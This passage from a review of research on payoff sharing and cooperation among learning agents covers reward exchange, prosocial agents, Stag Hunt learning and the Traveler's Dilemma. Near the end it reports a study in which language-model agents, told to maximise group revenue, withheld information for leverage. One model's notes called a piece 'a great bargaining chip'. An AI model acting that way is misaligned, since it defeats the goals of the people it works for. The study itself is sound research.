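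Willis and colleagues give two reasons for requiring dominance. A game may have several equilibria with the highest total payoff, so the agents may not know which to aim for. Even if there is only one, an agent may abandon it if it suspects that the others will.

Apt and Schäfer considered a requirement between the two, that every equilibrium have the highest possible total payoff. They found that often no welfare fraction is large enough to ensure this. For example, suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for every *a*, because if one agent switches to A alone, both still get nothing.

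Fear can make a large difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. In one of Hashidate's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 2. An agent that is sure its partner will cooperate needs a *w* of 1/3 to be willing to cooperate, but an agent that is sure its partner will defect needs a *w* of 1. At that value, it cares about its partner as much as about itself and is still only indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

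Hashidate assumes that each agent knows only its own *w*, and that the weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The game then has one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and another in which nobody does. The agents care about each other just as much in one as in the other, and only their expectations differ.

Hashidate also models agents that distrust their own estimate of how much others care. In an example with different payoffs, the agent's best guess is a 64% chance that its partner cares enough to make cooperation likely. With moderate distrust, the agent acts as if the chance were 36%, and with strong distrust, about 1%. A cautious agent may therefore get little reassurance from a partner's good intentions, even if they are real, but it has no such reason to discount a payment it is certain to receive.

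### Larger groups

Apt and Schäfer find the selfishness level by comparing what an agent gains by leaving the best outcome with what the whole group loses:

$$\text{appeal factor} = \frac{\text{gain to the agent}}{\text{loss in total payoff}}$$

An agent with a welfare fraction *a* will not deviate if *a* times the group's loss is at least as large as its own gain. The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor (the agent's gain divided by the group's loss) of any profitable deviation. If there are several best outcomes, Apt and Schäfer use the one with the smallest such number, excluding any from which an agent would gain by switching to another best outcome. In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1/4 and the total payoff falls by 1/2, so the level is 1/2.

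How this changes in a larger group depends on who benefits from each act of cooperation. The same two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma can grow in at least three ways:

- **Benefit to each partner.** An agent pays 1/4 to give every other agent 3/4. Apt and Schäfer study this version.
- **Divided benefit.** An agent pays 1/4 to create a benefit of 3/4, which the other agents split. Willis and colleagues study this one.
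- **Public good.** Each agent can contribute to a fund, which grows by half and is then split equally among everyone, including the contributors.

The conversion between the two measures for *n* agents is *s*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*) = (1 + *a*)/*a*. Combining it with the published formulas gives the largest share that agents can keep, followed by the welfare fraction they need:

| Agents | Benefit to each partner | Divided benefit | Public good |
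|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75%, 0.5 | 75%, 0.5 | 75%, 0.5 |
| 5 | 75%, 0.09 | 43%, 0.5 | 30%, 1.4 |
| 10 | 75%, 0.04 | 25%, 0.5 | 15%, 1.7 |
| 100 | 75%, 0.003 | 2.9%, 0.5 | 1.5%, 1.97 |

The gain from defecting in these games is the same whatever the others do, so the thresholds also hold for worst-case agents.

The two measures can give different impressions of the same game. With a divided benefit, agents in a group of 100 must give away 97% of their payoffs, which sounds much harder than giving away 25%. But the welfare fraction doesn't change, because each agent still has to value each partner's payoff at a third of its own and just has more partners. The public good becomes harder by either measure as the group grows. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit for the public good, the multiplier divided by the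 number of agents, and then estimates self-interest levels for trained agents.

### Paying only the agents who matter

Reward exchange splits the payoff an agent gives away equally among the others, which is wasteful if the agent depends on only a few of them. Willis and colleagues (2023) also let each agent choose how much of its payoff goes to whom. They look for the arrangement that maximizes the smallest share any agent keeps, while keeping cooperation dominant.

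Suppose agents stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. If each agent divides the payoff it gives away equally among the others, it can keep at most 60% in a group of three, and this share falls towards zero as the circle grows. If each agent gives a share only to the neighbour whose cooperation it benefits from, it can keep 75% however large the circle is. If everyone affects everyone else but the effect halves with each step around the circle, agents in a very large group can keep about 43%.

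Targeted payments don't always help. When one central agent deals with all the others, and the others don't deal with each other, the central agent has to give each of them a stake in its payoff. The smallest share is then no larger than it would be under equal division.

A computer can find the best arrangement by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. In tests by Willis and colleagues, the computing time roughly tripled with each added agent and reached 86 seconds for 17 agents on a laptop. Just listing the payoffs for 30 agents would take about 30 billion numbers.

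### Games in which no share is large enough

Some exchange of payoffs makes cooperation the better choice in every game that Willis and colleagues count as a social dilemma, because their definition requires each act of cooperation to raise the total payoff, whatever the others do. If all *n* agents keep 1/*n* of their own payoff and divide the rest equally among the others, each receives an equal share of the total, so each always does better by cooperating.

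The guarantee can fail if cooperating alone lowers the total payoff. In the Stag Hunt of Christianos and colleagues, it lowers the total from 4 to 3. Even if the agents split everything equally, the lone cooperator gets 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual defection, so cooperation isn't dominant. Agents with the same goal can therefore still fail to cooperate.

Sharing payoffs can even make matters worse. Imagine two firms that rent an office together for 3 and could share another for 1. A selfish firm moves first because it would rather pay 1 alone than half of the old rent, which is 1.5. The other firm follows, and each ends up paying 0.5. But the first move temporarily raises the total rent from 3 to 4. With a welfare fraction above 1/2, neither firm will move first, so both stay in the expensive office.

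Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) prove in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* that this problem is more general. Greater altruism can widen the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible result in cost-sharing games like this one, and in congestion games, where agents slow each other down by using the same roads or machines. But their bound on this gap shrinks as altruism increases in a simple class of congestion games where every agent picks one resource from the same list.

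A different difficulty arises when the best outcome requires some agents to defect. Willis and colleagues describe a three-agent game in which the total payoff is highest when exactly two cooperate. If each agent keeps 60% of its payoff, each of the three ways to arrange this is an equilibrium, but the agents have no basis for choosing who defects. They have to decide that in advance and then use unequal payments.

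Apt and Schäfer also find games with an infinite selfishness level. In their version of the tragedy of the commons, each agent takes a fraction $x_i$ of a resource and gets $x_i$ times whatever fraction remains. Two agents maximize their total payoff by taking 1/4 each. If one takes 0.01 more, it gains 0.0024 while the total falls by only 0.0001, an appeal factor of 24. If it takes only 0.001 more, the factor is 249. Since smaller steps have ever larger appeal factors, no finite *a* prevents all of them. Games in which firms compete over quantities or prices also have an infinite selfishness level.

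No finite share gives exactly the best total, but a moderate one comes very close. Without sharing, the two agents take 1/3 each and reach 89% of the best total. With *a* = 1 they take 2/7 each and reach 98%, and with *a* = 10 they reach more than 99.9%.

Worst-case agents face a more serious problem in this game. A partner that takes the whole resource leaves nothing for anyone, so it has no gain to share with the agent. The worst result of every action the agent can take is therefore zero.

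### Sharing a partner's losses

An agent with a stake in its partner's payoff also shares its partner's losses. Willis and colleagues state that their agents transfer losses in the same way as gains. Their agents can't destroy reward during a transfer, but a hostile partner might destroy it in the game itself.

Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each keep 70%, which is low enough to make cooperation dominant. Suppose one agent's partner can also defect and then destroy its own payoff. The agent's original payoff is then the same as if the partner had only defected.

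| Most damaging thing the partner can do | Worst result of cooperating | Worst result of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Defect and burn its payoff down to 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Defect and run up a loss of 1 | −0.30 | −0.125 |

A worst-case agent goes back to defecting as soon as its partner can burn its payoff, because there is no longer a gain to return. It would be better off without the exchange, when defecting would guarantee it 1/4 in all three cases. Limiting the exchange to gains protects the agent from the loss of 1, but it still defects because its partner can burn its payoff down to 0. The same is true for every *s* above zero.

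This objection rules out sharing as a guarantee, but it has less force for an agent with limited pessimism. A partner that burned its payoff by running up a loss of 1 against a cooperator would end up with −0.70, compared with 0.75 from cooperating. Once the exchange is in place, the agent should cooperate if it thinks the chance of such a loss is below about 22%. Joining the exchange may require more confidence. If the agent expects a partner that doesn't burn its payoff to defect anyway, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of burning is below about 8%.

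The losses occur only if the agents exchange rewards. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini study an agent that considers its partner's payoff when choosing an action but receives only its own. It multiplies the partner's payoff by an "attitude", which ranges from −1 for spite to 1 for equal concern. The agent estimates its partner's attitude over a series of different games and sets its own 0.1 higher, but never below 0 or above 1. It therefore gives no weight to the payoff of a clearly hostile partner, while two agents that both follow this rule raise their attitudes step by step until they fully cooperate.

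The agent has to learn its partner's attitude from the partner's actions, so that attitude has to last long enough to be learned. In Damer and Gini's simulations, the agent could follow gradual changes, but it learned nothing useful when the partner's chance of switching to a completely new attitude was above 5% per game.

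## Can learning agents find cooperation once payoffs are partly shared?

Sharing payoffs can make cooperation the better choice, but an agent that starts knowing nothing about the game still has to discover this by trial and error. In simulations, sharing usually makes learning agents more likely to end up cooperating, but in one game agents with a fully shared reward hardly cooperated.

### Why learners settle on the safe action

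Most agents in these studies are independent learners. Each adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Many use a policy gradient method, in which an agent keeps a probability for each action and repeatedly shifts these probabilities a little towards the actions that have earned more reward.

Christianos and colleagues describe how, in a Stag Hunt, learners that start out acting at random can push each other further and further towards the safe action.

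Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often policy gradient escapes this spiral. Let ε be what an agent gains by hunting with a hunter, divided by what it loses by hunting alone:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{R-T}{P-S}$$

An agent learns to hunt more only while its partner hunts with a probability above 1/(1 + ε). If both agents start with a random probability of hunting, the chance that at least one of them starts above this threshold is

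$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 + 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}$$

The agents can't learn to hunt together more often than this. The bound is loose, because an agent that starts above the threshold can still learn to hunt hare if its partner starts below it. If both agents follow the gradient exactly and in small steps, they learn to hunt the stag together only when the average of their starting probabilities is above the threshold. The table applies both results to the games that Tang and colleagues tested. In these games, each agent gets 4 if both hunt the stag, and an agent that hunts hare gets 3 if its partner hunts the stag and 1 otherwise. The payoff for hunting the stag alone varies.

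| Payoff for hunting alone | Threshold | Upper bound on success | Success with exact small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% | 4% |
| −20 | 95% | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 98% | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues also trained agents on these games with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. The agents rarely learned to hunt together, and did so less often as the loss grew.

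The theorem covers only games in which ε is below 1, which excludes the Stag Hunt with payoffs between 0 and 1, where ε is exactly 1. In that game, agents that follow the gradient exactly reach cooperation from half of all starting points. Learners can therefore reach the better equilibrium, but they nearly always miss it when hunting stag alone carries a large penalty. Caution also makes them more likely to miss it. In a Stag Hunt simulation in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the most risk-averse learners settled on hare and earned about 20 as a team, while the least risk-averse earned about 60.

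### Changing the payoffs during training

The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose is called reward randomization:

1. Draw several sets of payoffs at random.
2. Train a new pair of agents on each set.
3. Let every pair play the original game, and keep the pair that earns the most.
4. If necessary, train that pair further on the original game.

Some of the random games make hunting easy to learn. A pair that has learned to hunt together has no reason to stop under the original payoffs, because joint hunting is an equilibrium there. Tang and colleagues prove that with *N* random sets of payoffs, the chance of finding this equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, however risky the original game is. The chance is therefore at least 92% with five sets and more than 99% with ten.

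They also tested a ten-round Stag Hunt in which hunting stag alone paid −50. With ordinary training, the two agents earned a combined reward of 20, the total for always hunting hare. A pair trained on payoffs that rewarded only hunting stag together earned 74.76 in the original game, out of a possible 80. The experimenters chose the range of payoffs and picked the winning pair, so the agents didn't find cooperation unaided, but the pair kept cooperating after the original, unshared payoffs were restored.

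A fully shared reward is one of many ways to alter payoffs during training, and it isn't always a good one. Tang and colleagues tried it in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller cells. Two learning agents chase computer-controlled cells that flee. The agents catch more by working together, but the larger agent may eat its partner.

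In the standard version, an agent loses reward when its partner eats it. Sharing rewards raised the number of joint catches, meaning those made with the partner close by, from about 0.5 to 2.2 per game. In the "aggressive" version, an agent loses nothing when its partner eats it, and sharing left the number at 0.03. The eater still earned a bonus, so the pair gained whenever one ate the other, and the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner to be eaten. When the experimenters removed the bonus as well as the penalty, agents with a shared reward made 2.3 joint catches per game.

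### Making one or both agents prosocial

Some years earlier, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, had asked what a designer can achieve by controlling only one of the agents. They gave a prosocial agent a goal that mixes its own reward with its partner's:

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$$

For two agents, this is the same as reward exchange with a share *s* = 1 − α, except that the agents don't transfer any reward to each other. The designer sets α.

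Their analysis concerns basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which learning leads to each outcome. Each agent has a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the better action given that belief, and raises or lowers it after seeing what the partner does. An agent hunts if its belief is above

$$p^* = \frac{(P-S) - \alpha(T-S)}{R+P-S-T}$$

With the Stag Hunt payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent hunts stag if it believes the other agent will do so with probability above 1/2 − 3α/2. This threshold is 50% for a selfish agent (α = 0) and 20% for an agent with α = 0.2. At α = 1/3 the agent hunts stag whatever it believes, and a worst-case agent begins to cooperate at the same value.

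One prosocial agent can be enough. It hunts every time, and its selfish partner joins in after seeing this often enough to believe that the agent is more than 50% likely to hunt. The prosocial agent's own reward ends up higher, so the designer benefits even if that reward is all they care about. However, this requires a partner that learns. A worst-case partner would keep defecting, and the prosocial agent would keep hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer accept that selfish play is better against a partner that doesn't adapt enough.

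The experiments used policy gradient agents in a Stag Hunt where joint hunting paid 2, foraging always paid 1, and the payoff for hunting alone varied. Prosocial agents had an α of 0.5, so they weighted both agents' rewards equally. This made joint hunting more likely but not certain, and one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Success wasn't certain because the agents' starting beliefs still matter. If hunting alone pays −5, the formula requires a selfish agent to be 86% sure that its partner will hunt, and a prosocial agent to be 43% sure. A prosocial agent that hunts alone still scores −2, compared with 1 if both forage.

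With five agents, the effect of prosociality depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a weak-link game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward and each agent's effort reduces its own payoff, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the reward for success was high. An agent that raises its effort alone in this game lowers its own payoff and benefits nobody, so sharing payoffs gives it no added reason to do so.

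Peysakhovich and Lerer then moved to four games in which agents had to learn long sequences of moves:

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** Two agents on a small grid can pick plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that meets the stag alone loses points.
- **Harvest.** A young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, but an agent that waits may see its partner pick the plant first.
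- **Escalation.** The agents earn a point each time they step onto a marked square together. If one breaks off, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.
- **Escalation Pong.** The agents earn points by keeping a rally going in the video game Pong, and if one drops the ball, the other pays a growing penalty.

Prosocial preferences generally helped, though less in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest versions of Harvest. A single prosocial agent was useful in Harvest, where an agent moving at random often comes across a mature plant and its partner can easily learn to wait too. A single prosocial agent made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent, which usually meets it alone. Even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag unless its partner is also prosocial and so has a reason to help.

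### Letting agents give rewards away

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let selfish agents decide whether to share. Each agent hunts or forages, and the designer adds the option to give a gift with either action. A gift moves 10 points from the giver to its partner.

In a single round, an agent does better by keeping the 10 points, whatever its partner does. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that no agent gives a gift in any equilibrium where agents don't randomise, and that these equilibria are otherwise the same as in the original game. Gifts can therefore affect which equilibrium the agents reach, but the agents stop giving once they reach it.

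The agents learned with a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate rewards. Each agent received a reward of 2 for hunting jointly, 1 for foraging, and −2, −6 or −10 for hunting alone. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 training runs that ended in joint hunting.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone pays −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
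| Hunting alone pays −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone pays −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three agents, −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds, −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where learners almost always failed without them, and slightly hurt where learners had already done best. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding gift actions makes exploration harder, and that this matters more when the risk is low. Even with gifts, about four in five two-agent runs ended in foraging.

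Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to lower risk. Agents that still act at random often give gifts. If a lone hunter's partner happens to give one, the hunter ends the round with 4 instead of −6, so an early failure discourages it less from hunting.

This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift raises the average payoff of both actions equally. Wang and colleagues also model learning with exact gradients, where the reward an agent gives away matters too. An agent that often gives has a low average reward, so learning strongly reinforces whichever gift-free action it already takes more often. Two agents that start out leaning towards hunting can therefore settle on it before the losses from hunting without a partner drive them away.

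### Self-interest levels in Melting Pot

In 2025, Willis and colleagues measured how much payoff sharing learners need to cooperate in games too complicated to solve on paper. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated environments for testing groups of agents. The experimenters set the same value of *s*, the share of its own payoff an agent keeps, for every agent.

The experimenters deliberately started from selfish behaviour. Training began with one agent and no sharing, and they added agents one at a time until the game was full. They then lowered *s* in steps and trained the agents for another 9,000 episodes at each step. If even agents with selfish habits switch to cooperation at some value of *s*, cooperation is probably the only outcome that learning can settle on at that value.

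The experimenters repeated this process with five random starts. For each *s*, they compared the group's average total reward with the best average at any *s*, using Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference. They took the self-interest level to be the largest *s* whose result was not significantly worse than the best, with a cut-off of p = 0.1.

Around the threshold, the two games with seven agents gave these results:

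| Share kept | Weight on own reward relative to each partner's | Commons Harvest, total reward | Clean Up, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that regrow faster when more are left in the same patch, and a patch never recovers if they strip it completely. Groups of two to four selfish agents managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven quickly ate everything. As *s* fell from 0.33 to 0.29, the average total reward rose from 295 to 540, and the standard deviation across runs fell from 171 to 45. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between these two values of *s*. The agents still cooperated rather poorly, since a single trained agent alone in the game collected more than all seven together.

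In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, which takes time away from picking. Selfish agents did some cleaning but stopped as soon as apples appeared. In a recorded run with sharing, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of what the others picked. The estimated level is between 0.25 and 0.29, but it depends on the p-value cut-off. The result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so the more usual cut-off of 0.05 would give the same estimate as for Commons Harvest.

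The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has no self-interest level because it turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Sharing slightly lowered the total reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even without sharing, a selfish agent gains by eating green ones because its partners will later eat more of them too. But agents trained with all five present from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones came too late for them to learn the connection.

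Selfish habits seem to raise how much sharing agents need. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, a share slightly above the self-interest level also led to cooperation, though more slowly. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the agents did best at the self-interest level, even compared with a fully shared reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when its reward depends more on its own actions.

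Other built-in preferences also lead to cooperation in Clean Up. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists several, including a penalty for earning far more than the other agents. Agents may not need to see each other's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents that estimated the others' rewards still learned to cooperate, although agents that saw the true rewards produced more in Commons Harvest.

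### From a shared reward to new games

Agents that learned with a shared reward may not cooperate in games they didn't train on. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards and tested at intervals on other games. In a Stag Hunt, the model chose the better equilibrium less and less often as training went on, and its reasoning shifted from coordination towards caution.

At step 50 of training, the model contributed an average of 49% of what it had in a public-goods game. Its average contribution rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and recovered to only 50–53% by the end. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In this game, punishment had a much steadier effect than training on a collective reward did.

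### When exploration gets in the way

Agents have to explore to learn the payoff from cooperating, but each agent's exploration also disturbs what the others are learning. Weng and Lee (2026) studied this problem in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using 900 agents on a grid that each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. One neural network chose actions for all 900 agents and learned from their combined experience, but payoffs were not shared, so each agent's reward came only from its own games.

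A temperature parameter set how random the agents' choices were, and it fell gradually during training. Weng and Lee then stopped the learning and measured cooperation at a fixed low temperature. The more the agents had explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Training was stable, but the network learned almost equal values for cooperation and defection.

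Weng and Lee blame the combination of a shared network and too little information. Each agent saw only its own last move and those of its neighbours, so the network's input didn't show whether a defection was exploratory or habitual. When they added the current temperature and the stage of training to the input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Dividing the agents among ten separate networks worked less well. Heavy exploration affected these agents less, but they cooperated so little overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the threshold for a collapse from 55% cooperation to 15%.

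The result covers one learning algorithm and one game, and Weng and Lee expect that methods which model other agents may avoid the problem. One of their checks is also doubtful. They wanted to show that the agents defect even when they always choose the action they value most, but they set the temperature to 1. By their formula, this makes choices more random than in the main tests, where the temperature was 0.1.

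Exploration can also help agents cooperate. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) finds this for two players whose actions change the game they face. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), agents cooperated more when their exploration depended on their reputation. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) describes learners that explore less the more they earn. In a Stag Hunt, hunting together earns them the most, so they leave it least readily and spend most of their time doing it.

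## Why can agents with nearly the same goal still fail?

Two agents can agree almost completely about which results are good and still end up with one of the worst. Even if most of an agent's payoff comes from the joint result, the agent will take a small step away from cooperation if doing so slightly increases its payoff. Its partner may then have a reason to take the next step.

### The quality-choice game

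*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if both chose the same. The table shows each agent's payoff when both choose the same quality and when one of them then goes one level lower.

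| Quality both choose | Each gets | Agent that goes one lower gets | Its partner then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | – | – |

Suppose both agents start at quality 7. An agent that drops to 6 loses 1 because the service gets worse, but its bonus rises by 2. Its partner then gets 6 and does best by dropping to 5, which gives it 9. The first agent then does best by choosing 4, which gives it 8, and they continue until both reach 0. There each agent gets 2, and neither can do better on its own, because if only one raises its quality, it gets 0.

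The agents can also reach this result by reasoning alone. No belief about the partner justifies choosing 7. If the partner might choose 7 or 6, choosing 6 is better, and if the partner will certainly choose something lower, the agent should go lower still. Once both agents rule out 7, they can rule out 6 by the same argument, then 5, and after seven rounds only 0 is left. Game theorists call 0 the only rationalizable choice, meaning the only one an agent can justify if it assumes its partner is rational and reasons the same way. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, including Q-learning with random exploration, would also end up at 0.

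Trust doesn't help here, because an agent that is certain its partner will choose 7 should choose 6. A worst-case agent chooses 0, which guarantees it a payoff of 2, while any higher quality might earn it nothing.

The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. In the original story, two travellers claim compensation from an airline, which assumes the lower claim is honest. According to *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025), Basu meant it as a parable about how standard game-theoretic reasoning can lead to very unintuitive results.

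### Small steps make undercutting pay

Whether the agents can cooperate depends on which qualities they can choose. If the only options were 1 and 0, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cutting quality gives an agent 4 instead of 3 when its partner chooses 1. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) makes the same point about the last round of reasoning in the Traveler's Dilemma. If the only options were 7 and 0, the game would be a Stag Hunt. Cutting quality would give an agent 4 instead of 9 when its partner chooses 7, and an agent should choose 7 if it thinks its partner will do so with probability above 2/7.

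The payoff formula is the same in both cases. An agent that undercuts its partner gains half the bonus and loses an amount equal to the drop in service quality. Undercutting therefore benefits the agent whenever it can lower its quality by less than half the bonus. Even a bonus of 0.04 can start the decline in quality if agents can adjust their quality in steps of 0.01.

### High alignment, low welfare

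Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the agents in their game as almost perfectly aligned, and note that adding more quality levels can bring them as close to perfect alignment as one likes. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, prove a precise version of this claim. They study people who each hand their decisions to an AI agent. Their measure of how well the agents' goals fit together, called collective alignment, works as follows:

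1. Shift each agent's payoffs so that they average zero, and record their overall size $m_i$.
2. Divide each agent's shifted payoffs by $m_i$ to get $\nu_i$. Two agents with the same preferences now have the same numbers.
3. Add up all agents' shifted payoffs and divide by the sum of their sizes. The result, μ, represents the interests of the group.
4. Measure how far each agent is from the group, giving more weight to agents with stronger preferences:

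$$CA = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\lVert \mu - \nu_i \rVert$$

Agents with identical preferences score 1, and two agents in a zero-sum game score 0. (The definition allows other ways of centring and measuring the payoffs, but Sourbut and colleagues use the average and the ordinary length of a vector in their experiments.)

The proof uses a Traveler's Dilemma with *k* actions, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each agent wants exactly what its owner wants and always plays a best reply. The agents' payoffs never differ by more than 3/(*k* + 1), so collective alignment approaches 1 as *k* grows. But the agents still undercut each other down to the lowest claim, and the share of welfare lost at this only equilibrium also approaches 1.

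The same measure also works for the quality-choice game. The table below gives the welfare lost as a percentage of the gap between the agents' highest and lowest possible payoffs.

| Quality levels | Collective alignment | Welfare lost | Gain from undercutting by one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 70% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 97% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 1 |

By this measure, "almost perfectly aligned" fits the game with 1,000 levels but is generous for the game with eight. Alignment rises with the number of levels because the calculation covers every possible outcome, and the agents agree on most comparisons between outcomes. An agent deciding whether to undercut compares only two neighbouring outcomes, and it still gains 1 by undercutting.

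Sourbut and colleagues prove that high alignment limits the gap between the best welfare the agents can reach together and the welfare they would have if each got its favourite outcome. An outcome that is good for everyone therefore exists, but the agents may have no way to reach it.

### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested language models in a setting without a bonus for undercutting. Ten copies of one model work for a fictional company. One hundred pieces of information start out divided among the agents, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks. Sending is free and the sender keeps its copy. A directory lists who has what.

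A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the instructions tell all agents to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole group. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 five times each and compared their results with this ceiling.

Researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate inability from unwillingness. With automatic requests, the agents only have to send information and submit tasks, so a low score suggests they are withholding information. With automatic answers, the agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score suggests they can't do the job.

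| Model | Ordinary version | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the ceiling when other agents' answers were guaranteed, but only 15% when it had to provide the answers itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. More capable models weren't reliably more cooperative, and o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. However, eight models are too few to rule out a link between capability and cooperation.

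The agents also wrote private notes before acting. Yadav and colleagues found that 39% of o3's notes contained explicit language about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

Yadav and colleagues argue that an agent gains nothing by withholding information. That is true of a single request, but over 20 rounds a selfish agent might hope to trade it for something it needs. If all ten agents bargain this way, they spend rounds waiting for each other and the group earns less.

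The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. It did much worse with automatic requests than in the ordinary version, but only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, compared with 95% in the ordinary version, and withholding can't explain that drop. The many automatic requests may have distracted it, in which case the test partly measured inability too.

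Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **A spelled-out procedure.** They told the agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit tasks as soon as possible. GPT-5-mini completed 99% more tasks, o3 83% more and DeepSeek-R1 78% more.
- **A bonus for sharing.** The sender earned $1,000 for each piece it shared. The number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to 100, and GPT-5-mini completed 75% more.
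- **Less information about others.** They hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its low score, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks.

None of the remedies changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than 3%. The bonus had the largest effect on o3, the model whose notes mentioned withholding most often, but o3 still scored about half the ceiling. Newer models may behave differently.

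### Are these games contrived?

The quality-choice game may be weak evidence about real agents. Its result depends on a reward for being worse than one's partner, many small steps and agents that follow a long chain of reasoning to the end. People often don't reason that far. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* notes that people in experiments play far from the equilibrium of the Traveler's Dilemma. Alignment also helps in less contrived games. Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each and found that the welfare of the agents' owners rose with collective alignment.

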